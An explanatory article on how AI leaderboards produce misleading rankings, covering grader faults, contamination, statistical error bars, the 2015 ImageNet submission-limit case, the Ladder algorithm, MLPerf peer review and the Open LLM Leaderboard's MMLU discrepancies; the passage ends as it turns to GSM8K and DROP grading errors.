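# Failures of widely used AI leaderboards and how their maintainers responded

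## What a leaderboard is and how its ranking can be wrong

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, or systems built around them, by their scores on one or more benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as 500 programming problems and a program that tests each solution. Developers quote leaderboard positions when they release a model, and companies consult them when they choose one. Lawmakers have also begun to rely on benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act refers to them in its provisions on high-risk systems and on the classification of general-purpose models. The paper reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarking, more than half of them from 2023 or later.

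A leaderboard's maintainer is the person or group that runs it and decides what goes on it. Several widely used leaderboards have published misleading rankings, and their maintainers have responded in very different ways. A lot happens before a score reaches the table, which helps explain how a ranking can be wrong.

### From a task to a place in the table

Take an invented benchmark of 500 programming tasks and an invented model, D, which stands fourth with 79.4%.

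The harness is the software that gave D the tasks, collected its answers and computed the score. It wraps each task in a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, and fixes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Prompts and settings are not standardised. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself. Its *why benchmarking is hard* (2025) compares four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and lists four different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These differences matter little for recent models on such a simple test. One model averaged between 74% and 80% depending on the settings, and with only 198 questions, chance can explain that spread.

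For programming tasks, D also needs a scaffold, the program around the model that lets it open files, run commands and try again when something fails. The scaffold includes tools, prompts and limits on steps. Evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together, according to the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026). Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

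A model's score also depends on the computing resources it is given. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different resource limits. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from the tightest limit to the loosest. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, as infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. The rest came from solutions that only work with plenty of memory.

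Even the name "model D" can be ambiguous, because it can cover several versions, and different companies may run the same open model on their own machines. Epoch AI found that some providers cut answers short. In one case, the setting for reasoning effort never reached the provider, and three supposed levels of effort scored the same.

When an attempt ends, the grader decides whether it counts as correct. The grader is the part of the harness that compares an answer with the answer key, runs tests on a finished program, or asks a second language model for a verdict. In the simplest case it returns 1 or 0 for each task. D collects 397 ones, 397 divided by 500 is 79.4%, and the table sorts D in below a model with 80.0%. (Some leaderboards, of which Chatbot Arena is the best known, rank models by people's votes between pairs of answers instead.)

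### Four ways the ranking can mislead

Contamination occurs when a model has access to test questions or answers during training or testing. For example, a developer might train a model on web pages that include a forum thread with solutions to 60 of a test's 500 tasks. If the model repeats those solutions, its score partly measures memory. Agents that can search the web may also find answers during the test, so evaluators have to maintain lists of blocked sites. The usual defence is a held-out test set, whose questions or answers the maintainers keep private.

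A score can also come from a setup that others cannot reproduce. For example, a developer might report 84% with an unpublished scaffold when nobody else can get the same model above 78%. Readers often lack the details they would need to spot such a problem. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered results in 31 reporting formats and found that, averaged over the formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% gave the platform that served the model. Even one developer's scores may not be comparable between releases. The essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the benchmark's 500 tasks with a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500 and dropped the tool, and for Opus 4.6 it averaged 25 trials with reasoning switched on. In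 early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still collecting comments on a first draft of good practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

A ranking can also be wrong because the grader or answer key is faulty. If the key to a chemistry question lists option B and the right answer is C, every model that answers correctly loses a mark. Graders for programming tasks fail in less obvious ways. Anthropic describes Terminal-Bench tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the tests checked only one location, so an agent could write a working script and still fail. Liu found in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) that faulty grading code of this kind has reordered whole agent leaderboards.

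A silent change is a change to data, code, settings or listed models that alters scores or ranks without notice to readers. For instance, a maintainer might update the test code, lowering half the scores by two points, without saying so on the page. The new code may well be better, but the unannounced change misleads anyone who compares today's table with last month's or with a score in a paper.

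### How much one point is worth

Even a flawless harness leaves some uncertainty, because 500 tasks are only a sample of the tasks a benchmark could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard treatment. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent tasks right, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 500, the standard error is √(0.16/500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so for a score of 80% it runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

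The difference between two models' scores is subject to the errors in both. If their results were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, and a lead would have to be about 5 points to be statistically significant. Since both models faced the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing their results task by task, which removes the part of the error that comes from some tasks being easier or harder for both models. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the lead needed for significance falls to about 3.5.

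A one-point lead means the leader solved five more tasks. At that correlation, there are roughly 80 tasks that only one of the two models solved, so the leader might have solved 43 of these and the other model 38. Two equally good models would differ by at least five tasks about two-thirds of the time.

The formula can also make a benchmark look more precise than it is, because it assumes that questions are independent, and questions that share a reading passage are not. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one the formula gives.

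Scores are uncertain even for a reader who cares only about these 500 tasks, because a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on the fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and the error bars for the fixed questions are narrower but not zero. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes chance, did not help.

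Averaging repeated runs reduces the error. In one of their combinations, single runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the average of ten runs would have a standard error of about 0.35. A one-point lead would then be some evidence of a real difference on those exact tasks, but still weak evidence about other tasks. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for evaluations, says the literature has largely reported scores without error bars. For agent leaderboards, Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points until the setups are documented and matched.

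Unlike chance variation, a grader fault affects the same tasks in every run, so repeating the runs doesn't average it out. Suppose that in 15 of the invented benchmark's 500 tasks (3%), the tests look for the output file in a place that the instructions don't mention. D solved all 15 but saved its files elsewhere, so it failed the tests. The other models lost fewer marks because they sometimes guessed the location or would have failed the task anyway. The table below shows the results before and after the maintainer repairs the grader.

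| Model | Score before | Rank before | Tasks newly credited | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0% | 1 | 2 | 81.4% | 2 |
| B | 80.4% | 2 | 3 | 81.0% | 3 |
| C | 80.0% | 3 | 0 | 80.0% | 5 |
| D | 79.4% | 4 | 15 | 82.4% | 1 |
| E | 78.8% | 5 | 9 | 80.6% | 4 |

The repair changes all five ranks, although the models themselves are unchanged. If the repair had credited every model with the same fifteen tasks, every score would have risen by 3 points and the order would have stayed the same. A fault changes the order only if it affects some models more than others and their scores are close. The five models here started within 2.2 points of each other.

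### A survey of 1,045 leaderboards

In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined how leaderboards run from day to day, which had received little study. They treated leaderboards as software products that need maintenance. To find them, they searched for the word "leaderboard" on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and on Hugging Face Spaces, which hosts small web applications. They also downloaded the archive of Papers With Code, a site that collected published results, and followed links to spreadsheets and independent websites. They kept leaderboards that included at least one model with a billion parameters or more, and removed duplicates, empty pages and broken pages. That left 1,045 leaderboards, of which 566 were on Papers With Code. Where the documentation was unclear, they opened 1,485 discussions on GitHub and Hugging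 Face to ask the operators, and received replies to fewer than half.

They found five workflows. In the most common, used by 62% of the leaderboards, the maintainer gathers scores that someone else has computed. On 41%, the maintainer or an independent judge runs the models on the tasks and scores the results. On 9%, submitters run the tasks and send in their answers for grading. Under 3% use pairwise comparison, and under 1% rely on direct judgement of a model without any test run. The shares add up to more than 100% because some leaderboards use more than one workflow. Most of that 62% are on Papers With Code, where registered users could add, edit or delete results. Outside that site, nearly nine in ten leaderboards ran the models centrally.

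Zhao and colleagues call the recurring defects "smells", a software engineers' word for surface signs of a deeper problem. They list eight kinds: confusing, deprecated, inaccessible, misdisplayed, mismatched, missing, redundant and unresponsive entries. One leaderboard listed hundreds of scores of −1, and Papers With Code filed HumanEval, a test of programming, under image classification. Other defects change what a score means. For example, one table reported results from prompts with ten worked examples but gave the number of examples as zero. The researchers confirmed 476 cases, and 207 had been fixed by the end of the study. In 33 cases the operators knew of the problem and had chosen to leave it.

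Most of these faults are visible to an outsider who looks carefully. Zhao and colleagues could not detect contamination with their method, and they did not measure how far ranks moved. They state that 99% of the leaderboards had only one major release, but this figure needs caution because most Papers With Code pages gave no version history. Among the 479 leaderboards outside Papers With Code, only nine had more than one major release. The survey describes the field as of October 2024.

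### What a maintainer can do

A leaderboard's workflow limits how its maintainer can correct an error. A maintainer who copied a score from a paper can do little more than label or remove it, whereas one who kept the model's answers can score them again. Some maintainers try to catch errors before they spread by using result review, which means checking a submitted score before or after listing it. This takes staff time for every entry. Maintainers respond to known errors in seven main ways.

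- *Correct.* The maintainer repairs the task, answer key or code, which takes expert time for each item and leaves the existing scores out of date.
- *Re-run.* A re-evaluation runs the models again after the correction, and it costs money and needs models that are still available. Batzner and colleagues put a conventional question-and-answer test at roughly a dollar per model at mid-range prices, but the agent runs they list for one benchmark, CocoaBench, cost between $111 and $342 each.
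- *Re-grade.* The maintainer scores saved answers with the new grading code and runs no model. This is cheap if the answers survive, but it is a fresh measurement that can bring errors of its own, as Liu stresses.
- *Annotate.* A note beside the score costs almost nothing, and the wrong number stays in circulation. The shared results database of Batzner and colleagues works this way by design: its proposed rules mark records as superseded, disputed or retracted and never overwrite them.
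- *Remove.* Deleting a result protects new readers at the price of a gap in the record and, often, an argument with whoever submitted it.
- *Version.* Versioning gives each state of the data, code and settings a number, so that every score belongs to one state. The maintainer then has several states to document and support, as the text-embedding leaderboard MTEB does for its tasks, datasets, models and code, according to *Maintaining MTEB* (2025).
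- *Retire.* The maintainer closes the leaderboard or stops recommending it, which ends the upkeep but also gives up the audience and the run of comparable scores that made the table useful.

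## Before 2023: hidden test sets, submission limits and reviewed results

Before large language models, leaderboard maintainers worried mostly about overfitting, which here means adapting a system so closely to one test that its score no longer predicts its performance on new data. Their main defence was the held-out test set. An organiser published the questions, often photographs to classify, and kept the correct labels on a server. Competitors uploaded their predicted labels, and the server returned a score. They could not train on the correct labels, but every score revealed a little information about them.

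### How a hidden test set leaks

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the server reports exact scores. A competitor who changes one answer and resubmits can tell from the new score which answer is right. By repeating this for each question, the competitor can recover the whole answer key in about a thousand submissions.

There are faster ways. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a "boosting attack" that needs no knowledge of the questions:

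1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored 50% or better.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the lists that remain.

Each remaining list matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain is at least on the order of √(*k*/*n*), where *n* is the number of hidden labels. With 4,000 labels and 400 random lists, the combined list scores about 57%. On new questions it would score 50%, the same as guessing.

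Competitors can also overfit without meaning to, just by choosing their best result. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over, because the model with the lowest test error will tend to have a higher true error. Take 200 models that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a test of 10,000 questions. The standard error of each score is 0.4 points, and if the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the 200 will score about 81.1% on average. Variants of a single model share many of their mistakes, so the gain from choosing among them is smaller. (Selection of this kind came back in the 2020s, when developers tried out several private models on Chatbot Arena.)

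Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, splits its hidden labels into two parts. Scores on the first part appear on a public leaderboard during the competition. Scores on the second part decide the winner, and competitors see them only at the end. The split protects the final ranking but not the public one, so Kaggle also limits how often a team can submit.

### The 2015 ImageNet case

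ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its organisers ran an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, and a test server that research groups could use all year, with a limit of two submissions per week.

On 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had got round the submission limit by creating several accounts. On 2 June it identified the group as a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit of two a week would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

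The organisers said the extra submissions could have let the team pick the best of many similar systems by their test scores, for a "small but potentially significant advantage". They said the team could also have used the test data to decide which methods to develop further, a decision that should be based on the training and validation data.

A small advantage mattered because the leaders were close. The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. The classification test had 100,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 points at that error rate. Among 200 equally good systems with unrelated errors, the best would beat its true error rate by about 0.18 points by chance, compared with Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. The real gain from selection was probably smaller because the team was testing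 similar systems, and nobody outside the team could calculate how much it had gained by using test scores to guide its research.

The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May and told the Baidu team on 17 May. Five days later, after consulting senior researchers, they told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it not to submit to the server or the contest for 12 months. This included the contest's other tasks, because they shared parts of the data and the organisers were concerned about any new Baidu entry that built on the earlier results. Even if the team's score had been removed, the team would have kept what it had learned from the server. Press and blogs called the measure a ban, though the statement words it as a request.

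The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for "this mistake" in a message that the organisers published with their statement, and said that the team had added a note to its paper. The team later replaced the paper with a withdrawn version, according to dswalter's blog post *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*. After its own inquiry, Baidu said in a letter to staff that Wu had directed junior engineers to break the rules by submitting more than twice a week. Baidu dismissed him. Wu then told AIwire (2015) that his team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless".

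The organisers responded quickly and with unusual openness, publishing dates, counts and a chart of the team's submissions within three weeks of noticing the problem. They had been much slower to detect it. The submission limit applied to accounts, and the submissions went on for more than five months before the organisers linked the accounts to one team.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt had posted their paper in February 2015, while the Baidu team was still submitting. They proposed to control what the leaderboard reveals, with no limit at all on the number of submissions. Their algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

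1. Choose a margin η, and set the published best to infinity so that the first entry always counts.
2. When an entry arrives, compute its error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If this is lower than the published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again and reveal nothing about the new entry.

The table below shows five invented submissions with a margin of 1 percentage point.

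| Submission | Error on hidden labels | Error needed to register | Published best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | any | 24% |
| 2 | 23.4% | below 23% | 24% |
| 3 | 22.6% | below 23% | 23% |
| 4 | 22.1% | below 22% | 23% |
| 5 | 21.2% | below 22% | 21% |

The competitor learns only that submissions 2 and 4 did not meet the threshold. Changing one answer at a time no longer works, because a single answer never changes the score by a full point.

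The proof relies on the published score changing rarely. With a margin of 1 point, the score can improve at most about 100 times, however many entries the competitor submits. Every other submission gets the same reply as the one before. This limits the number of different courses the competition could take, so the usual statistical bound for models chosen in advance can cover all of them at once.

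Blum and Hardt define leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the published best and the true error rate of the best entry so far. For *k* submissions and *n* hidden labels, and with a suitable margin, they prove that with high probability the leaderboard error is at most

*O*(log^(1/3)(*kn*) / *n*^(1/3)).

The Ladder's error is at most a constant times the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of labels. The paper's introduction gives a slightly simpler form, with log *k* in place of log *kn*. Under Kaggle's method of publishing every score almost exactly, the error can grow with √*k*. With 100,000 labels, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √*k* by 10 and the Ladder's bound by about 1.09.

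The guarantee is still loose in absolute terms. For 100,000 labels, 1,000 submissions and a margin of 2.5 points, the theorem puts the published best within about 7.5 points of the truth with 99% probability, which is too loose to have separated Baidu from Google. But the bound has to hold against any strategy a competitor might devise, and ordinary competitors do much less damage. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can bring the worst-case error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*), even if all the entries are fixed in advance, which left a gap between the Ladder's guarantee and what might be possible.

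A fixed margin is hard to choose before a competition starts, so the paper includes a version that sets the margin automatically. It compares each new entry with the best one so far, question by question, and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. Miller later recommended the same paired comparison for language models. Blum and Hardt call their use of it "primarily heuristic", because the entries depend on earlier scores and the comparison is repeated many times.

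They tested this version in two experiments. In the first, they ran the boosting attack against a public leaderboard that used 4,000 labels. Kaggle's method reported scores far better than the entries deserved, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. In the second, they replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. Among the top ten, two entries swapped places on the final leaderboard and three changed places on the public one, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The Ladder did little harm to honest competitors in this replay, but the original competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay could not show much benefit either.

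The Ladder alone would not have prevented Baidu from benefiting from its 30 accounts, because a team can collect feedback from every account if each has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden labels needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest ignoring accounts and keeping one Ladder for each rank in the table. A new entry then has to beat the holder of a rank by the margin to take that rank.

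### Whether years of reuse had spoiled the rankings

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same few test sets for almost ten years. In theory, much of the apparent progress might have been overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by rebuilding the test from scratch.

The researchers collected new photographs from Flickr, ImageNet's original source, choosing only images uploaded at about the same time as those in ImageNet. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, as the ImageNet researchers had done, and gave them very similar instructions and grids of 48 candidate images. At least ten workers judged each image. The researchers drew a new test set of 10,000 from the images that passed and ran existing models on it, from the early neural network AlexNet to the best models of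 2018.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The order of the models hardly changed, as a selection from their results shows.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
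| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The changes at the top of the ranking are within sampling error. The first two models tie at 72.2%, with a confidence interval of almost one percentage point either way.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Chance could account for about one point at this sample size. Overfitting should have hurt the later models most, since their designers had had the most opportunity to learn from the test. In fact the better models lost slightly less. A straight line fits the results well,

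new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%,

so each point gained on the old test was worth 1.11 points on the new one. That left the images themselves. To see how much the selection of images could matter, the researchers built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. When they matched the original set's distribution of worker agreement, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When they took only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, it fell by 3.2, and with the images that workers had selected most often, it rose by 2.1. A choice that most readers would take for a technicality had moved the average score by 14 points.

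This is limited evidence about hidden test sets, for two reasons. Recht and colleagues can't rule out overfitting that affected every model's score by the same number of points, although this wouldn't change the ranking. They also chose to replicate ImageNet's validation set because most papers reported results on it, but its labels were public. The test server that the Baidu team had queried used a different set of labels.

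Kaggle's leaderboards allow a cleaner comparison because the hidden data is usually split at random into one part for public scores and another for final scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Few competitions showed the pattern expected from overfitting, in which public scores keep rising while final scores stall. In the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores rose together, and among the top 10% of submissions they differed by about one percentage point at most.

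Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps, but these had other problems. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. Another used only 90 examples for its public leaderboard, and a third drew its 4,000 examples from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. They also found more signs of mild overfitting as they looked at smaller effects, and their most sensitive test often rejected chance alone as an explanation for the gaps.

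Roelofs and colleagues studied scores and chose not to analyse changes of rank, because entries with nearly equal scores can change places by chance. Later accounts sometimes miss this distinction. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites the study as showing that public leaderboards predicted the final rank order remarkably well, which Roelofs and colleagues did not set out to test.

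One suggested reason that reuse did so little harm is that researchers behave rather like the Ladder, building on a new method only if it clearly beats the old best. Another is that the models people train are too similar to one another to overfit to the quirks of a test set. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour either explanation. The number of possible answers may also matter. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on automated research agents, cites earlier work in which reusing a test set did less harm when each question had many possible answers.

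### Review by competitors: MLPerf

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that compares hardware and software by the time they take to train or run AI models. Submitters run the tests on their own machines, so a server with hidden labels could check their answers but not their speed. The submitters are also mostly companies with products to sell. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind MLPerf, therefore has rivals inspect each other's work before it publishes any results.

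The submission rules of MLPerf, in their May 2024 version, set out a sample schedule:

1. *Submission.* By a Friday deadline, every company hands in its results together with the code, logs, scripts and a description of the system. For products already on sale, the material has to be sufficient for someone else to reproduce the result. Half an hour after the deadline, all submitters receive a summary of everyone's scores.
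2. *Objections.* Over the next week, each submitter has to review at least one other submission. An objection cites the offending lines of code and the rule they break, and carries the names of the objecting company and of its target. Audit results are due by the end of the same week.
3. *Decisions.* In the second week the submitters answer, and a review committee rules on each objection. The committee looks for "grudging consensus" and votes if it finds none.
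4. *Fixes.* In the third week, companies correct their code and results or withdraw them. If an objector is not satisfied, the committee can accept the fix, ask the company to withdraw, or move the result to the Open division, where models may differ and direct comparison is harder.
5. *Publication.* In the fourth week, MLCommons releases all the results at once, along with the code.

In an audit, someone other than the submitter inspects the machine. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Audit Guidelines*, the auditor checks that the processors, memory and network cards match the submitted description, and that the software matches the submitted code. The submitter has to explain any discrepancy in writing.

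The committee includes a representative of every submitter, and members may vote on objections to their own company's results. The reason given in the rules is a "balance of interests", since every competitor is in the same position. Each company has one vote, and a random number generator decides any tie that nobody else can break. The committee can waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the competitive order, as long as the company corrects it next time.

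Review can change which division a result appears in, as well as its value. In the August 2022 inference round, the committee eventually accepted some object-detection results from Qualcomm and its partners in the Open division. Other results from the same systems went into the Closed division, which is meant for like-for-like comparison. A reader who saw only the speeds could have missed that the results were in different divisions.

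Errors still get through, so MLCommons has a procedure for challenging published results. Any member can object by email. A panel of at least four working-group chairs screens the complaint and, if it has merit, appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a short report that includes the submitter's reply. The rule covers submissions that broke the rules and would lose more than 5% of their performance once fixed. That threshold is about as large as the measurement noise. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, results vary by roughly 2.5% either way for imaging benchmarks and 5% for the others, even after averaging several runs. MLCommons also notes on that page that it sometimes modifies or invalidates published results, and links to a log of the changes.

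Readers can therefore find out that a published number has changed, which most leaderboards of the time did not allow. But the committee's deliberations and votes during the pre-publication review are confidential, and MLCommons eventually deletes the private repository that holds the objections. Companies can also run the benchmarks without going through the review, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to label those results as unverified.

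The procedure takes about a month and depends on rivals who have the expertise and motive to read each other's code. Submitters must also share that code, which developers of closed AI models rarely do.

### Canary strings

The classifiers in the ImageNet study learned from a fixed set of training images, but language models learn from text collected across the web. Contamination can therefore happen by accident, even if the developer never submits to a leaderboard.

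In the early 2020s, BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tasks for language models, introduced a canary string in its files. This is a long sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else, so developers can search their training data for it and discard every document that contains it. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that researchers can also check whether a finished model is able to reproduce the string, which can help them detect contamination after training.

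Checking whether a model can reproduce a canary string gives suggestive evidence at best of whether it has seen the test questions. The model may have learned the string from a web page that discusses canary strings and contains no test questions. It may also have seen the questions without the string, for example in a forum post that quotes one of them, and so be unable to reproduce it.

The string prevents contamination only if developers choose to act on it, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models. In 2023 OpenAI found that material from BIG-bench itself had got into GPT-4's training data.

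According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, Google removes text that matches known benchmark questions instead of filtering by canary string. This catches copies that lack the string. However, according to the post, it works only for benchmarks that Google has thought to include, and it can let through related material, such as a model's worked solutions or a discussion of a question's correct answer. A developer could use both filters, since searching for a fixed string takes little compute.

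## 2023 to 2025: Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard

From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face, the company behind a large site for sharing AI models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard for open large language models (LLMs). Because anyone can download and run an open model, Hugging Face could test every model itself, with the same harness on the same machines, instead of relying on submitters' own runs as MLPerf does.

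The leaderboard began after a research team at Hugging Face tried to compare several released models and found it nearly impossible, according to the company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Papers and announcements gave scores without code that others could run, and mostly used whatever prompts and settings suited the model best. The team decided to run the models itself, with the same questions in the same order. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, an essay by an early contributor, describes the leaderboard as an internal evaluation tool that became a way for people to discover models.

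Users submitted models to a queue, and the leaderboard tested them in order of arrival, using spare capacity on Hugging Face's computing cluster. It ran the tests with the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source library from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI. The leaderboard's own code started the runs, stored the results in a dataset and displayed them. At first it averaged models' scores on four multiple-choice tests: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (picking the likely next step in a description), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU (general knowledge).

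By June 2024 the leaderboard had evaluated more than 7,500 models, and two million people had visited it in ten months. Developers used its scores to choose models and to judge their own progress, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Challenging Human-Level Models*. A hobbyist who had modified an open model could have it scored for free, by the same method used for Meta's models.

### One test, three implementations

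In mid-2023 users noticed that LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, scored much lower on MMLU than Meta's paper had reported. The lower score put LLaMA behind its rival Falcon. Analytics India Magazine reported that the researcher Yao Fu ran the test himself without special prompting and found LLaMA ahead. A user who replied in the leaderboard's discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* blamed an outdated version of the harness and said the largest LLaMA model's correct score was 63.7%.

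The maintainers investigated and published their findings in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, and at least three public programs could run it. The team at the University of California, Berkeley, that created the test had released one, which Meta had adapted for its paper. Stanford had written another for HELM, its collection of benchmarks, and the leaderboard used a third, from EleutherAI.

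All three programs gave the model the same questions, each after five worked examples, but the prompts differed slightly. Berkeley's and Stanford's began with a line naming the subject, which EleutherAI's left out. Stanford's and EleutherAI's put "Question:" before the question, and only EleutherAI's put "Choices:" before the options.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The programs also differed in how they used these probabilities to decide which option the model had chosen.

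- *Berkeley's original* compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. It ignored every other token.
- *Stanford's HELM* looked at the text the model would actually produce. If that wasn't the correct letter, the model got no mark.
- *EleutherAI's harness* compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the words after it. It added up the logarithms of the token probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities.

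An invented example shows how the three can disagree. The correct answer is B. The model gives 30% to the word "The" as the next token, 20% to "B", 15% to "A" and less to "C" and "D". Berkeley's program sees that B leads among the letters and awards the mark. HELM does not, because the model would have written "The". To apply EleutherAI's method, suppose that the words of option B have a probability of 5% once the letter is given, and the words of option A 10%. The complete answer B then gets 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 and the complete answer A gets 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the harness records A and the model loses the mark. (Longer answers tend to lose out under this method, which is why the harness can also divide by the number of tokens.)

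Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. The table gives six of them.

| Model | Berkeley original | Stanford HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

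LLaMA-65B scored almost 15 points lower on EleutherAI's harness, the program the leaderboard used, than on the original program. Falcon-40B dropped about 3 points and moved from third place to first. The weakest models scored higher on the harness, including Falcon-7B, which rose from the level of guessing to 35%. Across all eight models, the gap between best and worst was 38 points on the original program and 19 on the harness, so the leaderboard made strong and weak models look more alike than Meta's method did.

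Hugging Face did not name one method as correct. Comparing only the letters gives the model a hint by ruling out every other reply, which may help weak models too much. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models don't always provide. While the maintainers were writing their post, EleutherAI's volunteers changed the harness to match the original program. Hugging Face adopted the new version and began rerunning the whole leaderboard, which it expected to take several weeks.

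Outsiders still had trouble reproducing the leaderboard's scores. In *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, win7785 asked which version of the harness the leaderboard used and reported that LLaMA-7B scored 35.6% on MMLU when run on the harness, compared with 38.3% on the leaderboard. In August 2023, ykoreeda reported in *MMLU reproducibility issue* that averaging the harness's subject scores did not give the listed MMLU score. A maintainer replied that the leaderboard applied its own processing to the results, which meant that naming the harness version helped but did not fully specify the calculation.

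### GSM8K and DROP

In the original four tests, models picked from given options. In the autumn of 2023 the maintainers added WinoGrande, which also has fixed options, and two tests in which models write their own answers. These were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and DROP, a reading test in which many questions require counting or arithmetic. The maintainers ran more than 2,000 models on the new tests. clefourrier (2023) announced in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* that the order of the pretrained models hardly changed, while many of the larger fine-tuned models (those given further training for a particular purpose) moved. The grader now had to find answers in free text, and it made errors on both GSM8K and DROP.

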